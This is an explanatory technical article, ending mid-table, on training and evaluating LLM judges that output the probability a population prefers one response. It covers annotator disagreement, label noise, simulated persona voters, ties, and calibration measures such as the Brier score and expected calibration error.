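# Calibrating probabilistic LLM judges to a target preference distribution

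## What is a probabilistic LLM judge?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that assesses the responses of other language models. Usually, it receives a prompt (such as a user's question) and two responses, then outputs which response is better. A probabilistic judge receives the same input but outputs the probability that a person drawn from a given population would prefer the second response. Some researchers call either kind an autorater.

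Judges have two main uses (*From Calculation to Adjudication*, 2024; *FairJudge*, 2026). Developers rank models by having a judge compare their answers to the same questions. They also use a judge's verdicts as training data, so that a model learns to produce the kind of response the judge prefers, which is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Using a judge takes less time and human labour than collecting votes from people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which gave the practice its name, used 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on 80 questions. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) reports that its smallest judge evaluates 5,000 pairs of responses in three minutes on eight graphics processors.

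### Two pairs with the same winner

Suppose 100 people compare two summaries of a news article, A and B, and 52 of them prefer B. The same people then compare two answers to a question about bus times, and 98 prefer B because A gives the timetable for the wrong day. An ideal discrete judge, which outputs only a winner, would output "B" both times, while an ideal probabilistic judge would output the fraction of people who prefer B, 0.52 for the summaries and 0.98 for the answers.

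Choosing B disappoints 48 people in the first case and two in the second. This loss of information also adds up over many comparisons. If people prefer model B's responses by 52 to 48 on each of 100 prompts, a judge that always names the majority's choice gives model B all 100 wins, even though it would get about 52 per cent of the people's votes.

Discrete judges are usually tested by how often their verdicts agree with the vote of a randomly chosen person, which doesn't show whether a judge can tell pairs of responses that divide people from pairs on which they agree. Zheng and colleagues found that, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with human labellers 85 per cent of the time, while the labellers agreed with one another 81 per cent of the time. A judge can beat the agreement between humans just by being good at guessing the majority preference. If a share *p* of the population prefers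 B, and *p* is above one half, the verdict "B" agrees with a random person with probability *p*. Two people drawn independently agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is smaller unless everybody agrees. At a split of 80 to 20, the figures are 80 and 68 per cent. Zheng and colleagues themselves read their result as closeness to the majority. When they counted ties, and verdicts that changed with the order of the responses, as a third outcome, the figures fell to 66 and 63 per cent.

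### The task stated formally

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, give the problem a compact form. Let *x* stand for a pair, meaning a prompt together with response A (shown first) and response B (shown second). Draw a person at random from the chosen population and write *Y* = 1 if that person prefers B, *Y* = 0 if the person prefers A. Given the pair, *Y* follows a Bernoulli distribution, which describes a single toss of a possibly biased coin:

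$$Y \mid x \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p^*(x)), \qquad p^*(x) = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid x).$$

The parameter *p*\*(*x*) is the target probability. It depends on the chosen population, and a sample of labels gives only an estimate of it, but defining it requires neither a correct answer nor a scale of quality. The judge reports its own probability *p*(*x*), and the aim is for *p*(*x*) to equal *p*\*(*x*) on every pair. This condition, called distribution matching, is stronger than calibration, which only requires each reported probability to equal the average of *p*\*(*x*) over the pairs that receive it.

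A user who needs a winner can choose B whenever *p*(*x*) exceeds one half, but can't recover *p*(*x*) from the winner alone.

The value *p*\*(*x*) measures how many people prefer B, not how much better B is. If everyone finds B very slightly better, *p*\*(*x*) is 1. It is 0.5 if half the population strongly prefers a blunt answer and the other half strongly prefers a gentle one, and also if nobody cares and everybody picks at random. Li and colleagues blur this distinction in the prompt they give their judges. They ask for the probability that B is better, but then explain that 1.0 means B is clearly better and 0.5 means the two are of similar quality, which describes a gap in quality rather than a share of people. An untrained model that follows this instruction literally is estimating a different quantity from the one it will be scored on. Training on vote shares can move its estimates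 towards the intended meaning, even though the wording of the prompt stays the same.

A neighbouring kind of system, the reward model, also yields probabilities of preference. As *JudgeBench* (2024) explains the difference, a reward model scores each response separately, and the response with the higher score wins. To turn two scores *r* into a probability, developers typically assume the Bradley–Terry model,

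$$\Pr(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}.$$

This assumption rules out cycles. In a real population, one majority may prefer B to A, another C to B, and a third A to C, but no three scores can reproduce that pattern. A pairwise judge can represent such cycles, which Li and colleagues count as an advantage. However, nothing in the set-up guarantees that the judge's probabilities are consistent with each other. Even for a single pair, the probability it gives B over A and the probability it gives A over B after the responses are swapped may not add up to 1.

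### What the output looks like

One of the pairs in Li and colleagues' test data starts from the question of how to get rid of a rash on the neck. Response A is a long list of remedies: creams, aloe vera, tea tree oil, and something it calls a "rash shot". Response B is one sentence telling the user to see an allergist. Ten labels split evenly, five for each response. (The labels came from Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, prompted with a variety of personas, and not from people.) Condensed and paraphrased, one trained judge's output on this pair was:

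> *Reasoning:* Response A offers many treatments, but it is long and some of its suggestions could mislead. Response B gives no treatment but points to a professional. B is better, though not by a wide margin.
>
> *Probability that B is better:* 0.75

In the actual output, tags replace the two labels. One pair encloses the optional reasoning, and another, named "prob_rb_better", encloses the number so that a simple program can find it by matching the text. The model's number missed the estimated target by 0.25. A discrete version of this judge would have output "B", which nobody could have called wrong because the preference labels were split five to five.

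Three other versions of the same model, Qwen-2.5-7B, produced 0.15, 0.90 and 0.00 on this pair, each after a fluent paragraph of reasons. One pair is not enough to rank methods, but it illustrates why the task is difficult. A language model can write a plausible case for either response, and the number it produces may depend on which case it happens to write.

### How a model produces and learns such a number

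A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A number such as 0.75 may take up several tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into next-token probabilities, which add up to 1. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

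There are two ways to get a probability from an LLM judge. If the prompt asks for a single letter, one can read off the next-token probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B", whichever letter it then writes. This gives the verdict-token probability. If the prompt asks for a number, the number the model writes is the stated probability. A model can put nearly all its next-token probability on "B" and still write 0.6 when asked for a number. Li and colleagues train the stated probability, arguing that it leaves room for written reasons and takes a single run of the model.

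When the model writes such reasons before its answer, they are called a chain of thought. They can affect the answer because every later token depends on the text before it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics questions, with the responses in both orders. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, the count fell to 6. The test was small and used questions with a right answer, so it does not show that reasoning helps a judge estimate how people will split.

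Two training methods are common in this field. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example inputs with the desired outputs, and training adjusts the model to make each token of those outputs more probable. For a probabilistic judge, the desired output contains the estimated target, such as 0.70 when seven of ten annotators prefer B. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs instead of being given desired ones, a program assigns each a reward, and training makes the outputs with higher rewards more likely. For a probabilistic judge, the program can extract the judge's number and score it against a single label, A or B, so even a pair labeled by one annotator is useful for training.

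### From majority labels to distributions

The first trained judges learned from one verdict per comparison. In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on 300,000 comparisons, each labelled "1", "2" or "Tie". GPT-3.5 supplied the labels, and the researchers discarded any that changed when the two responses swapped places. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 score the responses in their 100,000 training examples, and the higher score decided the winner. A gap between 10 and 1 carries more information than a verdict alone, but it reflects one model's opinion of quality and is weak evidence of how many people would agree. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) compares these two judges with Auto-J and Prometheus, and lists human annotation as the source of training labels only for Auto-J.

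Wang and colleagues also removed pairs on which people disagreed significantly from their human-labelled test set. Three people annotated each of 2,500 pairs independently, and 1,000 pairs remained after the removal. A high score on that set is evidence that a judge does well on pairs where people mostly agree, but it doesn't show how the judge would do on the rest.

Annotation researchers had already faced the same choice. According to Li and colleagues, statistical models of agreement date back to the 1950s, and a classic example is Dawid and Skene's 1979 model. It infers a single true label from several unreliable annotators, so it treats disagreement as noise. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in 2019 and Nie and colleagues in 2020 instead found stable, reproducible disagreement on many items in natural language inference. This is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.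 If a fresh group of annotators would split the same way as the first, the split is a property of the item, and a model can try to predict it.

In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to LLM judges. They trained a model's verdict-token probabilities to match the distribution of human labels, and compared the result with the same model trained only on the most frequent label. For Qwen2.5, on an inference dataset with five annotators per item, training on the distribution reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution and the human one (zero for a perfect match) from 0.72 to 0.31. Accuracy at picking the most frequent label barely changed, from 92.6 to 93.0 per cent, so accuracy alone would hardly distinguish the two models. On the chatbot comparisons that Zheng's group had collected, the divergence fell much less, from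 0.83 to 0.68. This may be partly because some of those comparisons have only one human vote, which gives a poor estimate of a distribution.

A few months later, Li and colleagues used written probabilities, and used reinforcement learning when each pair had only one label. Later work has begun to use such probabilities. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) turns a judge's preference probability into a rule for when the judge should withhold its verdict.

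### The case for a plain verdict

Discrete judges became standard because their verdicts are easy to produce and check, and developers can use them without first deciding which population's preferences they represent. Their training data is also cheap to label. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most existing datasets have only one annotation per item, and for the price of ten labels on one pair, a developer could get one label on each of ten pairs. Probabilistic judges can share this saving, because reinforcement learning can train them on the same single labels.

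A better argument concerns questions with a correct answer. If one of two programs runs and the other crashes, the judge should name the one that runs. Li and colleagues treat such tasks as a special case in which the target distribution puts all its probability on one answer. This is right if a checkable answer replaces the vote, or if everyone in the population can see the error. Otherwise, the target can favor the wrong answer. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer an elegant proof with a mistake in its fourth line to a clumsy but sound one. The target probability for the faulty proof is then 0.6, so a judge that matches the target perfectly also favors the faulty proof.

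Wang and colleagues discarded their contested pairs for a similar reason, arguing that judging them takes knowledge that annotators lack. Li and colleagues respond that even qualified people disagree because they weigh criteria such as safety and helpfulness differently. Both are surely right about some pairs. Annotators probably split over the two summaries because their tastes differ, but they split over the proofs because only some of them noticed line four. It is impossible to tell from a vote count alone which kind of split it records, so whoever builds the judge has to decide, for each kind of task, whether the population's opinion is worth predicting.

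## Whose preferences make up the target, and how many labels does it take to estimate them?

A developer who decides that a population's opinion is worth predicting still has to say which population, and then has to estimate its opinion from a limited number of labels. Li and colleagues define the target one person at a time. Let *h* stand for an annotator, and let *p*ₕ(*x*) be the probability that this annotator prefers B on the pair *x*. The target is the average over the population:

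$$p^*(x) = \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[p_h(x)\right].$$

If everyone has a fixed opinion about the pair, each *p*ₕ(*x*) is 0 or 1, and the target is the fraction of people who prefer B. For someone who might choose either one, *p*ₕ(*x*) is between 0 and 1.

One label per person can't distinguish a population split evenly into two opposed camps from one in which everybody is undecided and has *p*ₕ(*x*) = 0.5, because the target is 0.5 in both cases. Asking the same people twice would help. In the divided population everybody repeats their earlier answer, while undecided people repeat it only half the time. In general, the variance of a single label splits into two parts:

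$$p^*(1-p^*) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[p_h(1-p_h)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_h(p_h).$$

The expectation on the right measures how much individuals waver in their own choices, and the variance measures how much they differ from one another. The target probability determines only the sum of these two terms.

Real annotators seem to do some of both. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures how much each annotator's answers vary within a theme in the PluriHarms dataset, relative to a random baseline for the same person. Most annotators were more consistent than their baseline. Scores varied continuously across annotators, with no separate cluster of careless people to remove. However, the measure compares answers to different items, so some of the variation may come from real differences between the items.

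### A different population has a different target

Suppose 30 per cent of experts and 80 per cent of ordinary readers prefer B to A. The target probability for B is then 0.3 for experts, 0.8 for readers and 0.55 for an equal mixture of the two. The pair has no single true value, and even the majority's choice depends on the group.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, ran into this problem with SummEval, a dataset of summaries scored by three experts and five crowdworkers, which they converted into pairwise comparisons. They hid one person's labels ("A", "tie" or "B") and predicted them from the remaining evidence. No method they tried did best on both groups. MACE, an older method that learns from the labels which annotators to trust, correctly predicted 69.1 per cent of crowdworkers' labels but only 38.0 per cent of experts' labels. The researchers' own method, which also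 used verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, reached 42.3 per cent on crowdworkers and 65.3 per cent on experts.

Their explanation is that crowdworkers outnumber experts and so dominate any consensus of the human labels, while the LLM's verdicts are closer to the experts' idea of quality. If this is right, a developer who pools whatever labels are available in effect chooses the group that supplied most of them as the target population.

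### The noise in a vote share

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) spells out an assumption that researchers usually make about preference data: one annotator's label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. Under this assumption, the vote share from *m* independently chosen annotators is correct on average, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\hat p_m(x)\right] = \frac{p^*(x)\,(1-p^*(x))}{m}.$$

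For a pair with *p*\*(*x*) = 0.7, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.46 with one label, 0.26 with three and 0.14 with ten. A developer would need 84 labels on that pair to reduce it to 0.05.

Majority labels suffer from the same noise. If 70 per cent of the population prefers B, a majority of three annotators still picks A about 22 per cent of the time. If only 55 per cent prefer B, the figure rises to 43 per cent, which is close to a coin toss. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) draws the same conclusion about human judgements of creative writing. When annotators agree at close to chance level, the majority vote mostly reflects who happened to be in the sample.

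ChaosNLI, which collected 100 annotations for each of a selected set of inference examples, provides direct evidence of this. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) reports that in ChaosNLI the majority label among 100 annotators differed from the original majority label on 25 per cent of the examples from one source dataset and 32 per cent of those from another.

The variance formula also assumes new, independent annotators for each pair. If the same ten people label every pair, adding more pairs doesn't average out their shared tastes. The vote shares then estimate the opinion of those ten people, which may differ from the population's.

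### Even a perfect judge has a measured error

Nobody can observe *p*\*(*x*), so researchers usually score a judge against a vote share. If the annotators are independent of the judge, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p(x)-\hat p_m(x))^2\right] = (p(x)-p^*(x))^2 + \frac{p^*(x)\,(1-p^*(x))}{m}.$$

Even a perfect judge, with *p*(*x*) = *p*\*(*x*), has a nonzero expected squared error because of sampling noise in the labels. On pairs with *p*\*(*x*) = 0.7, this error is 0.021 against ten-vote shares and 0.21 against single labels, which would seem very poor if zero were the standard.

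This floor is the same for every judge tested on the same pairs, so it doesn't bias the difference between two judges' errors, but it does distort their ratio. Suppose one judge has a true squared error of 0.02 and another has 0.01. Measured against ten-vote shares on these pairs, their errors would be about 0.041 and 0.031. The second judge's true error is half the first's, but its measured error is only about a quarter lower.

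The floor can be estimated from the votes if each pair has at least two. If *v* is the vote share on a pair with *m* votes, the average of *v*(1 − *v*)/(*m* − 1) over the test pairs is an unbiased estimate of the average sampling noise. Subtracting it from the measured error gives an estimate of the judge's own error.

Li and colleagues report squared errors against ten-vote shares without subtracting sampling noise. With ten votes, that noise adds at most 0.025 to the expected error, whichever pairs are used. Their lowest reported error is 0.076, so noise explains at most a third of it, and the rest is the judges' own error.

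### Why the target needs no quality scores

The target has a separate value for each pair, so it can contain the cycles that Bradley–Terry scores rule out. For example, take three responses to the same prompt and a population made up of three equally large groups:

| Group | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| People who care most about accuracy | A, B, C |
| People who care most about brevity | B, C, A |
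| People who care most about warmth | C, A, B |

Two thirds of people prefer A to B (the accuracy and warmth groups), two thirds prefer B to C (the accuracy and brevity groups), and two thirds prefer C to A (the brevity and warmth groups). The population's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each individual's ranking is consistent.

In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of two thirds corresponds to odds of two to one and a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. If A is 0.69 above B, and B is 0.69 above C, then A is 1.39 above C, and the model predicts that 80 per cent of people prefer A to C. In fact 33 per cent do. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model wrongly predicts an even split on all three pairs, and collecting more labels does not correct the error.

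Like a probabilistic judge, a set of three reward models, one for each group, can represent this cycle. If a developer counted the response each model scores higher as a vote, the winning response in each comparison would get two thirds of the votes.

The Bradley–Terry assumption is popular because it reduces the number of labels needed. Twenty responses form 190 pairs, but 19 score differences determine all the predictions. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) models pooled human preferences with one score per item because few human comparisons are available. With *N* items and *n* human comparisons, the expected excess loss from estimating the scores is approximately (*N* − 1)/(2*n*). The paper reduces this to *d*/(2*n*) by using comparisons from LLM judges to find *d* directions along which the human scores may vary. Its analysis also shows that if the human scores don't lie along those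 directions, the resulting error remains as *n* grows and eventually exceeds the reduction in estimation loss.

A language model that reads both responses can also share information between pairs by applying what it learns from one comparison to others with similar text. It doesn't need scores to do this, but it isn't guaranteed to generalise correctly.

### Human labels

A developer who wants human labels can collect several votes on each pair or spread single votes over many pairs. Most preference datasets with repeated votes have only a few per pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required three to five independent annotators per sample, who answered on a graded scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction. If each answer is reduced to a vote, the vote share for a pair with *p*\*(*x*) = 0.7 has a standard deviation between 0.20 and 0.26. This is adequate for averages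 over thousands of pairs but too noisy to reveal much about any particular one.

Published datasets often omit individual votes, even when several people labeled each item. The original release of HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, contained only the mean scores of five annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that a later update added the individual annotations, and argues that all preference datasets should include them so that researchers can study where disagreement comes from.

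Requiring repeated labels quickly shrinks a dataset. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses vote shares as training targets, so it drops every comparison with fewer than two labels. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) wanted examples where at least two annotators, and at least a third of the total, disagreed with the majority. So few examples qualified that they settled for 200 per dataset. Larger panels exist for related tasks. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used 550 raters and collected ten judgements per item, about 23,000 in all, on which of two actions was preferable in a described situation.

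Single votes can still be used for training, because each is correct on average and a model can average out the noise over similar pairs. Li and colleagues trained better judges by labeling many pairs once than by collecting the same number of labels on fewer pairs. Testing is harder, because one vote per pair is not enough to separate the judge's error from sampling noise.

### A simulated population

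Li and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash vote ten times on each of thousands of response pairs. For each vote, a program chose one of seven personas at random and put its instruction at the top of the prompt, followed by the question and both responses. The model had to name either A or B as the winner. The researchers set the temperature to 1, so the model sampled from its own next-token probabilities without sharpening or flattening them.

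| Persona | Expected share of votes | What the instruction emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday user | 40% | The most satisfying and clear response, as a regular person sees it |
| Factual and technical specialist | 10% | Factual correctness and precision |
| Safety and privacy advocate | 10% | Safety and ethical responsibility |
| Empathetic communicator | 10% | Tone and respectful language |
| Concision champion | 10% | Directness, with a penalty for needless length |
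| Nuance and depth seeker | 10% | Depth and nuance, as an academic researcher sees them |
| Creative and arts critic | 10% | Originality, style and engagement |

The everyday user has four times the weight of any other persona. All seven instructions mention helpfulness and accuracy, so the personas differ mainly in what they add to that common standard. The procedure produced about 110,000 votes: 50,000 single votes for reinforcement learning, 50,000 for supervised fine-tuning (ten on each of 5,000 prompts), and 10,000 for testing (ten on each of 1,000 prompts).

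The target probability for this population is exactly 0.4 times the everyday user's *q*ₖ(*x*) plus 0.1 times the *q*ₖ(*x*) of each of the other six personas, where *q*ₖ(*x*) is the probability that Gemini chooses B under persona *k*. The votes are independent draws, so the variance formula holds without the usual concerns about how annotators were recruited.

The target depends on the choice of weights, however. Suppose the everyday user and the concision champion always prefer B, and the other five personas always prefer A. The target for B is 0.5 with the current weights. If all seven personas had equal weight, it would be 2/7, or about 0.29, and a judge trained on the resulting votes would learn to favour A.

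Random selection of personas also adds avoidable noise. In about 35 per cent of ten-vote samples, the safety advocate doesn't vote at all. Assigning four votes to the everyday user and one to each other persona would have represented the population exactly. If each persona always gave the same answer on a pair, the vote share would then have equalled the target.

### Do simulated votes split the way people do?

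Let *q*\*(*x*) be the simulated population's target, and let *p*\*(*x*) be the human one. The expected squared distance between a simulated vote share and the human target is

$$(q^*(x)-p^*(x))^2 + \frac{q^*(x)\,(1-q^*(x))}{m}.$$

Extra simulated votes shrink only the term with *m* in it, so they can't correct for a simulated population that differs from the real one. Li and colleagues test the finished judges on human data, but they report no comparison between persona votes and human votes on the same pairs. Evidence on whether the simulation matches people therefore has to come from other studies, which mostly suggest that language models agree with each other too much.

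In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students and several LLMs labelled the same 300 pairs of responses. The students agreed with each other nearly 80 per cent of the time, while the LLMs did so more than 90 per cent of the time. The students all had research interests in computer science, so a broader group would probably have agreed less.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures the same problem differently, by estimating how many independent voters would carry as much information as a panel whose errors overlap. On three inference datasets, nine LLM judges were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while human panels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8. Adding more judges of the same kind would not raise the LLM figure above about 2.6. Seven instructions to a single model seem unlikely to do better than nine different models.

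Ni and colleagues come closest to testing repeated votes. They asked models ten times for the most likely human label, with some randomness, and counted the answers, then compared this with asking once for the proportion of annotators who would give a positive label. The stated proportion tracked human disagreement better in 95 per cent of the 120 matched settings, while repeated sampling was better at finding the majority label. Models trained by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers did worse than their conventional counterparts on the examples that divided annotators most. In the sample of these models' outputs that Ni and colleagues read, most treated all annotators as applying the guidelines in the same way.

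None of these models received personas, which might have spread their votes out. But Ni and colleagues' results on HelpSteer2 preferences are weak even when models state proportions directly, with a best correlation of 0.23 between predicted and observed disagreement. Part of the shortfall must come from having only a handful of annotators, who give a rough measure of disagreement. On the divisive HelpSteer2 pairs, a small model fine-tuned on human labels missed the observed split by 0.094 on average, against 0.180 for the best LLM without examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned model's result is less impressive given that the minority share on those pairs is at least a third by construction. A program that always answered 0.5 would never miss by more than 0.17, and would miss by 0.1 on a pair that split three to two.

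In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with one another only 56 per cent of the time, but an LLM's choices correlated at 0.49 with the share of people who preferred each argument. The model's choices therefore contain some information about the size of the majority. However, the model still only chose between arguments, and the correlation doesn't show whether simulated votes would divide in the right proportions.

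Better personas may help. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate 32 real annotators one at a time by giving a model up to eight of each person's earlier judgements, sometimes with a transcript of the person explaining them. At best, this raised accuracy by 9.9 percentage points over the same model with no information about the person. The explanations helped most, while records of how people had moved through the interface often made the predictions worse. Citing earlier work, He and colleagues also warn that persona descriptions can be too sparse to predict preferences on a particular task. This warning may also apply to Li and colleagues' descriptions, which are a few sentences each.

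A simulated population can be accurate on average even if it gets individuals wrong, because their errors can cancel. However, He et al. found that the people whose judgements diverged most from the consensus were harder to simulate. If models tend to replace these people's votes with the consensus view, the errors will all favour the majority and make it too large. Li et al.'s labels are still a good test of whether training can match a known distribution, but this evidence makes them a doubtful measure of how people divide.

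### Ties

Forcing a choice between A and B affects *p*\*(*x*) even when the annotators are human. Suppose 20 per cent of people prefer A, 40 per cent prefer B and 40 per cent see no difference. If the indifferent people choose at random, the target probability for B is 0.6. If they all click on the first response and A comes first, it is 0.4. Discarding their answers makes it 0.67. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* allowed neutral answers, which made up 7 per cent of the total, and counted each as half a vote for each response. In the example above, that rule also gives 0.6, without relying on indifferent people to choose randomly.

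Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal how many people are indifferent. An even split is compatible with any share of ties from zero to nearly everyone, and no amount of forced-choice data narrows the range. Their own model therefore has three outcomes and two numbers for each pair. One number, *θ*, expresses the direction of preference, and the other, *τ*, expresses the tendency to tie:

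$$(\pi_A, \pi_T, \pi_B) = \frac{(e^{\theta},\; e^{\tau},\; e^{-\theta})}{e^{\theta}+e^{\tau}+e^{-\theta}}.$$

With *θ* = 0 and *τ* = 2, about 79 per cent of people see a tie. If *τ* is −3 instead, only about 2 per cent do, and the rest divide evenly between A and B. A judge that reports one probability would give 0.5 in both cases.

The researchers checked this on 1,000 artificial comparisons with known parameters. When the simulated annotators could answer "tie", the bias in the estimated tie probability disappeared as data accumulated. When the program turned each tie into a random vote for A or B, the estimates stayed about 0.1 too low, and the error in *τ* was roughly ten times as large.

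When ties are allowed, some annotators choose the neutral option more often than others. Ten of He and colleagues' annotators judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, and their rates of "neutral" answers on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.73. The share of ties on a pair therefore depends on the annotators' habits as well as on the responses. Zhang and colleagues account for this by estimating how each human annotator's answers relate to the underlying verdict.

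LLM annotators choose ties much less often than people do. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people comparing two dialogues answered "about the same" in 22 per cent of ratings, while GPT-5-mini chose a tie on 7.4 per cent of pairs and Gemma 4 on 0.6 per cent. Adding a tie option for simulated annotators would probably not be enough to reproduce the human rate of ties.

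In their evaluation, Li and colleagues call a pair a "tie" when ten annotators, each required to pick a side, split five to five. They exclude these ties from the calibration tests. But when the simulated population is evenly divided on a pair, ten votes split five to five only about a quarter of the time. The other three quarters of such pairs get a majority label by chance and stay in the tests.

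## What does calibration mean for a choice between two responses?

The tests from which Li and colleagues drop these ties are tests of calibration, a weaker condition than distribution matching. A judge is calibrated if, among all the pairs to which it gives the probability *c*, people prefer B in a fraction *c* of cases:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid p(x) = c\right] = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ that the judge reports.}$$

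A judge that matches the target on every pair meets this condition, because the pairs it assigns *c* are exactly those with *p*\*(*x*) = *c*, and on each of them a random person prefers B with probability *c*. Li and colleagues list this implication among the benefits of training a judge to match the target.

The reverse implication fails, because calibration only constrains averages. Suppose a test set contains every pair in both orders. The targets for the two orders are *p*\*(*x*) and 1 − *p*\*(*x*), which average one half. A judge that always outputs 0.5 is therefore perfectly calibrated on this set, even though its output gives no information about which response is preferred. Li and colleagues' training data has this form, since they duplicate each pair with the responses swapped and the label flipped.

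Less extreme cases are more common. Suppose a judge relies only on length and gives a 0.7 probability that B is preferred whenever B is longer. If the targets for those pairs range from 0.4 to 1 and average 0.7, the judge is calibrated. Its probabilities are fine for predicting the total number of votes the longer responses will get, but they are unreliable for individual pairs.

A calibrated 0.5 may come from pairs that divide people evenly or from pairs whose responses the judge can't tell apart. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) traces a long-standing confusion to this ambiguity. Some researchers read a model's probability as its confidence that its own answer is correct, and others read it as the share of people who would choose a label. Several standard explanations of calibration fit both readings. The paper argues that one distribution can't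 represent both, and that the model's distribution should represent human variation while a separate mechanism predicts the model's errors.

Li and colleagues also intend their number to represent disagreement among people. They note that expressing the judge's own ignorance as well might require a distribution over *p*(*x*), which would complicate training. However, a single number can't fully separate the two. If a judge can't tell whether the target for a pair is 0.2 or 0.8, and both are equally likely, reporting 0.5 minimizes the expected squared error.

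### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. To find its expected value on one pair, write *Y* − *p* as (*Y* − *p*\*) + (*p*\* − *p*) and square it. The cross term vanishes because *Y* equals *p*\* on average, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p(x)-Y)^2 \mid x\right] = (p(x)-p^*(x))^2 + p^*(x)\,(1-p^*(x)).$$

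This is the earlier formula for the error against a vote share, with a single vote. The judge controls only the squared distance from the target, so its expected score is best when it reports *p*\*(*x*). On a pair that splits 70 to 30 in favour of B, some possible reports score as follows (lower is better):

| Report | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| The target, 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The verdict "B", counted as 1.0 | 0.30 |
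| One random person's label, counted as 0 or 1 | 0.42 |

On this pair, a judge that reports 0 or 1 does worse than one that reports 0.5. In general, naming the majority's choice beats reporting 0.5 only if more than three quarters of the population agree with it. Li and colleagues point out more broadly that any judge or human annotator who reports only 0 or 1 does worse than one who reports *p*\*(*x*), as long as some pairs divide people. Their derivation also covers a judge whose number varies from run to run, which adds the number's variance to the expected score. A judge that reports 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half would score 0.22 on this pair.

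In 1973 Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed how to divide the average Brier score of a whole set of forecasts into interpretable parts. Group the *N* test pairs by stated probability, so that *n*ₖ pairs receive the probability *p*ₖ. Let ȳₖ be the fraction of votes for B in that group and ȳ the fraction in the whole set. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

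Reliability, despite its name, is an error, and it is zero for a calibrated judge. Resolution is large when the judge separates pairs on which people favour B from pairs on which they favour A. Uncertainty depends only on the test set. The table applies the formula to a large set in which half the pairs have a target of 0.9 and half have a target of 0.1:

| Judge | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
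|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reports 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reports 1 and 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Only the judge that outputs just 1 and 0 is miscalibrated, but it is far more informative than the judge that always outputs 0.5.

The average squared distance from the target can be divided in a similar way:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p-p^*)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(p-\mathbb{E}[p^*\mid p])^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p^*\mid p)\right].$$

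Calibration makes the first term on the right zero. Distribution matching also requires the variance to be zero, so pairs with the same stated probability must have the same target. The judge that always reports 0.5 has a variance of 0.16, which no measure of calibration can detect.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Because a judge may state many different numbers, the evaluator sorts its predictions into bins. In each bin the evaluator takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Here is an example with 100 pairs and one vote on each:

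| Stated probability | Pairs | Average stated | Fraction preferring B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

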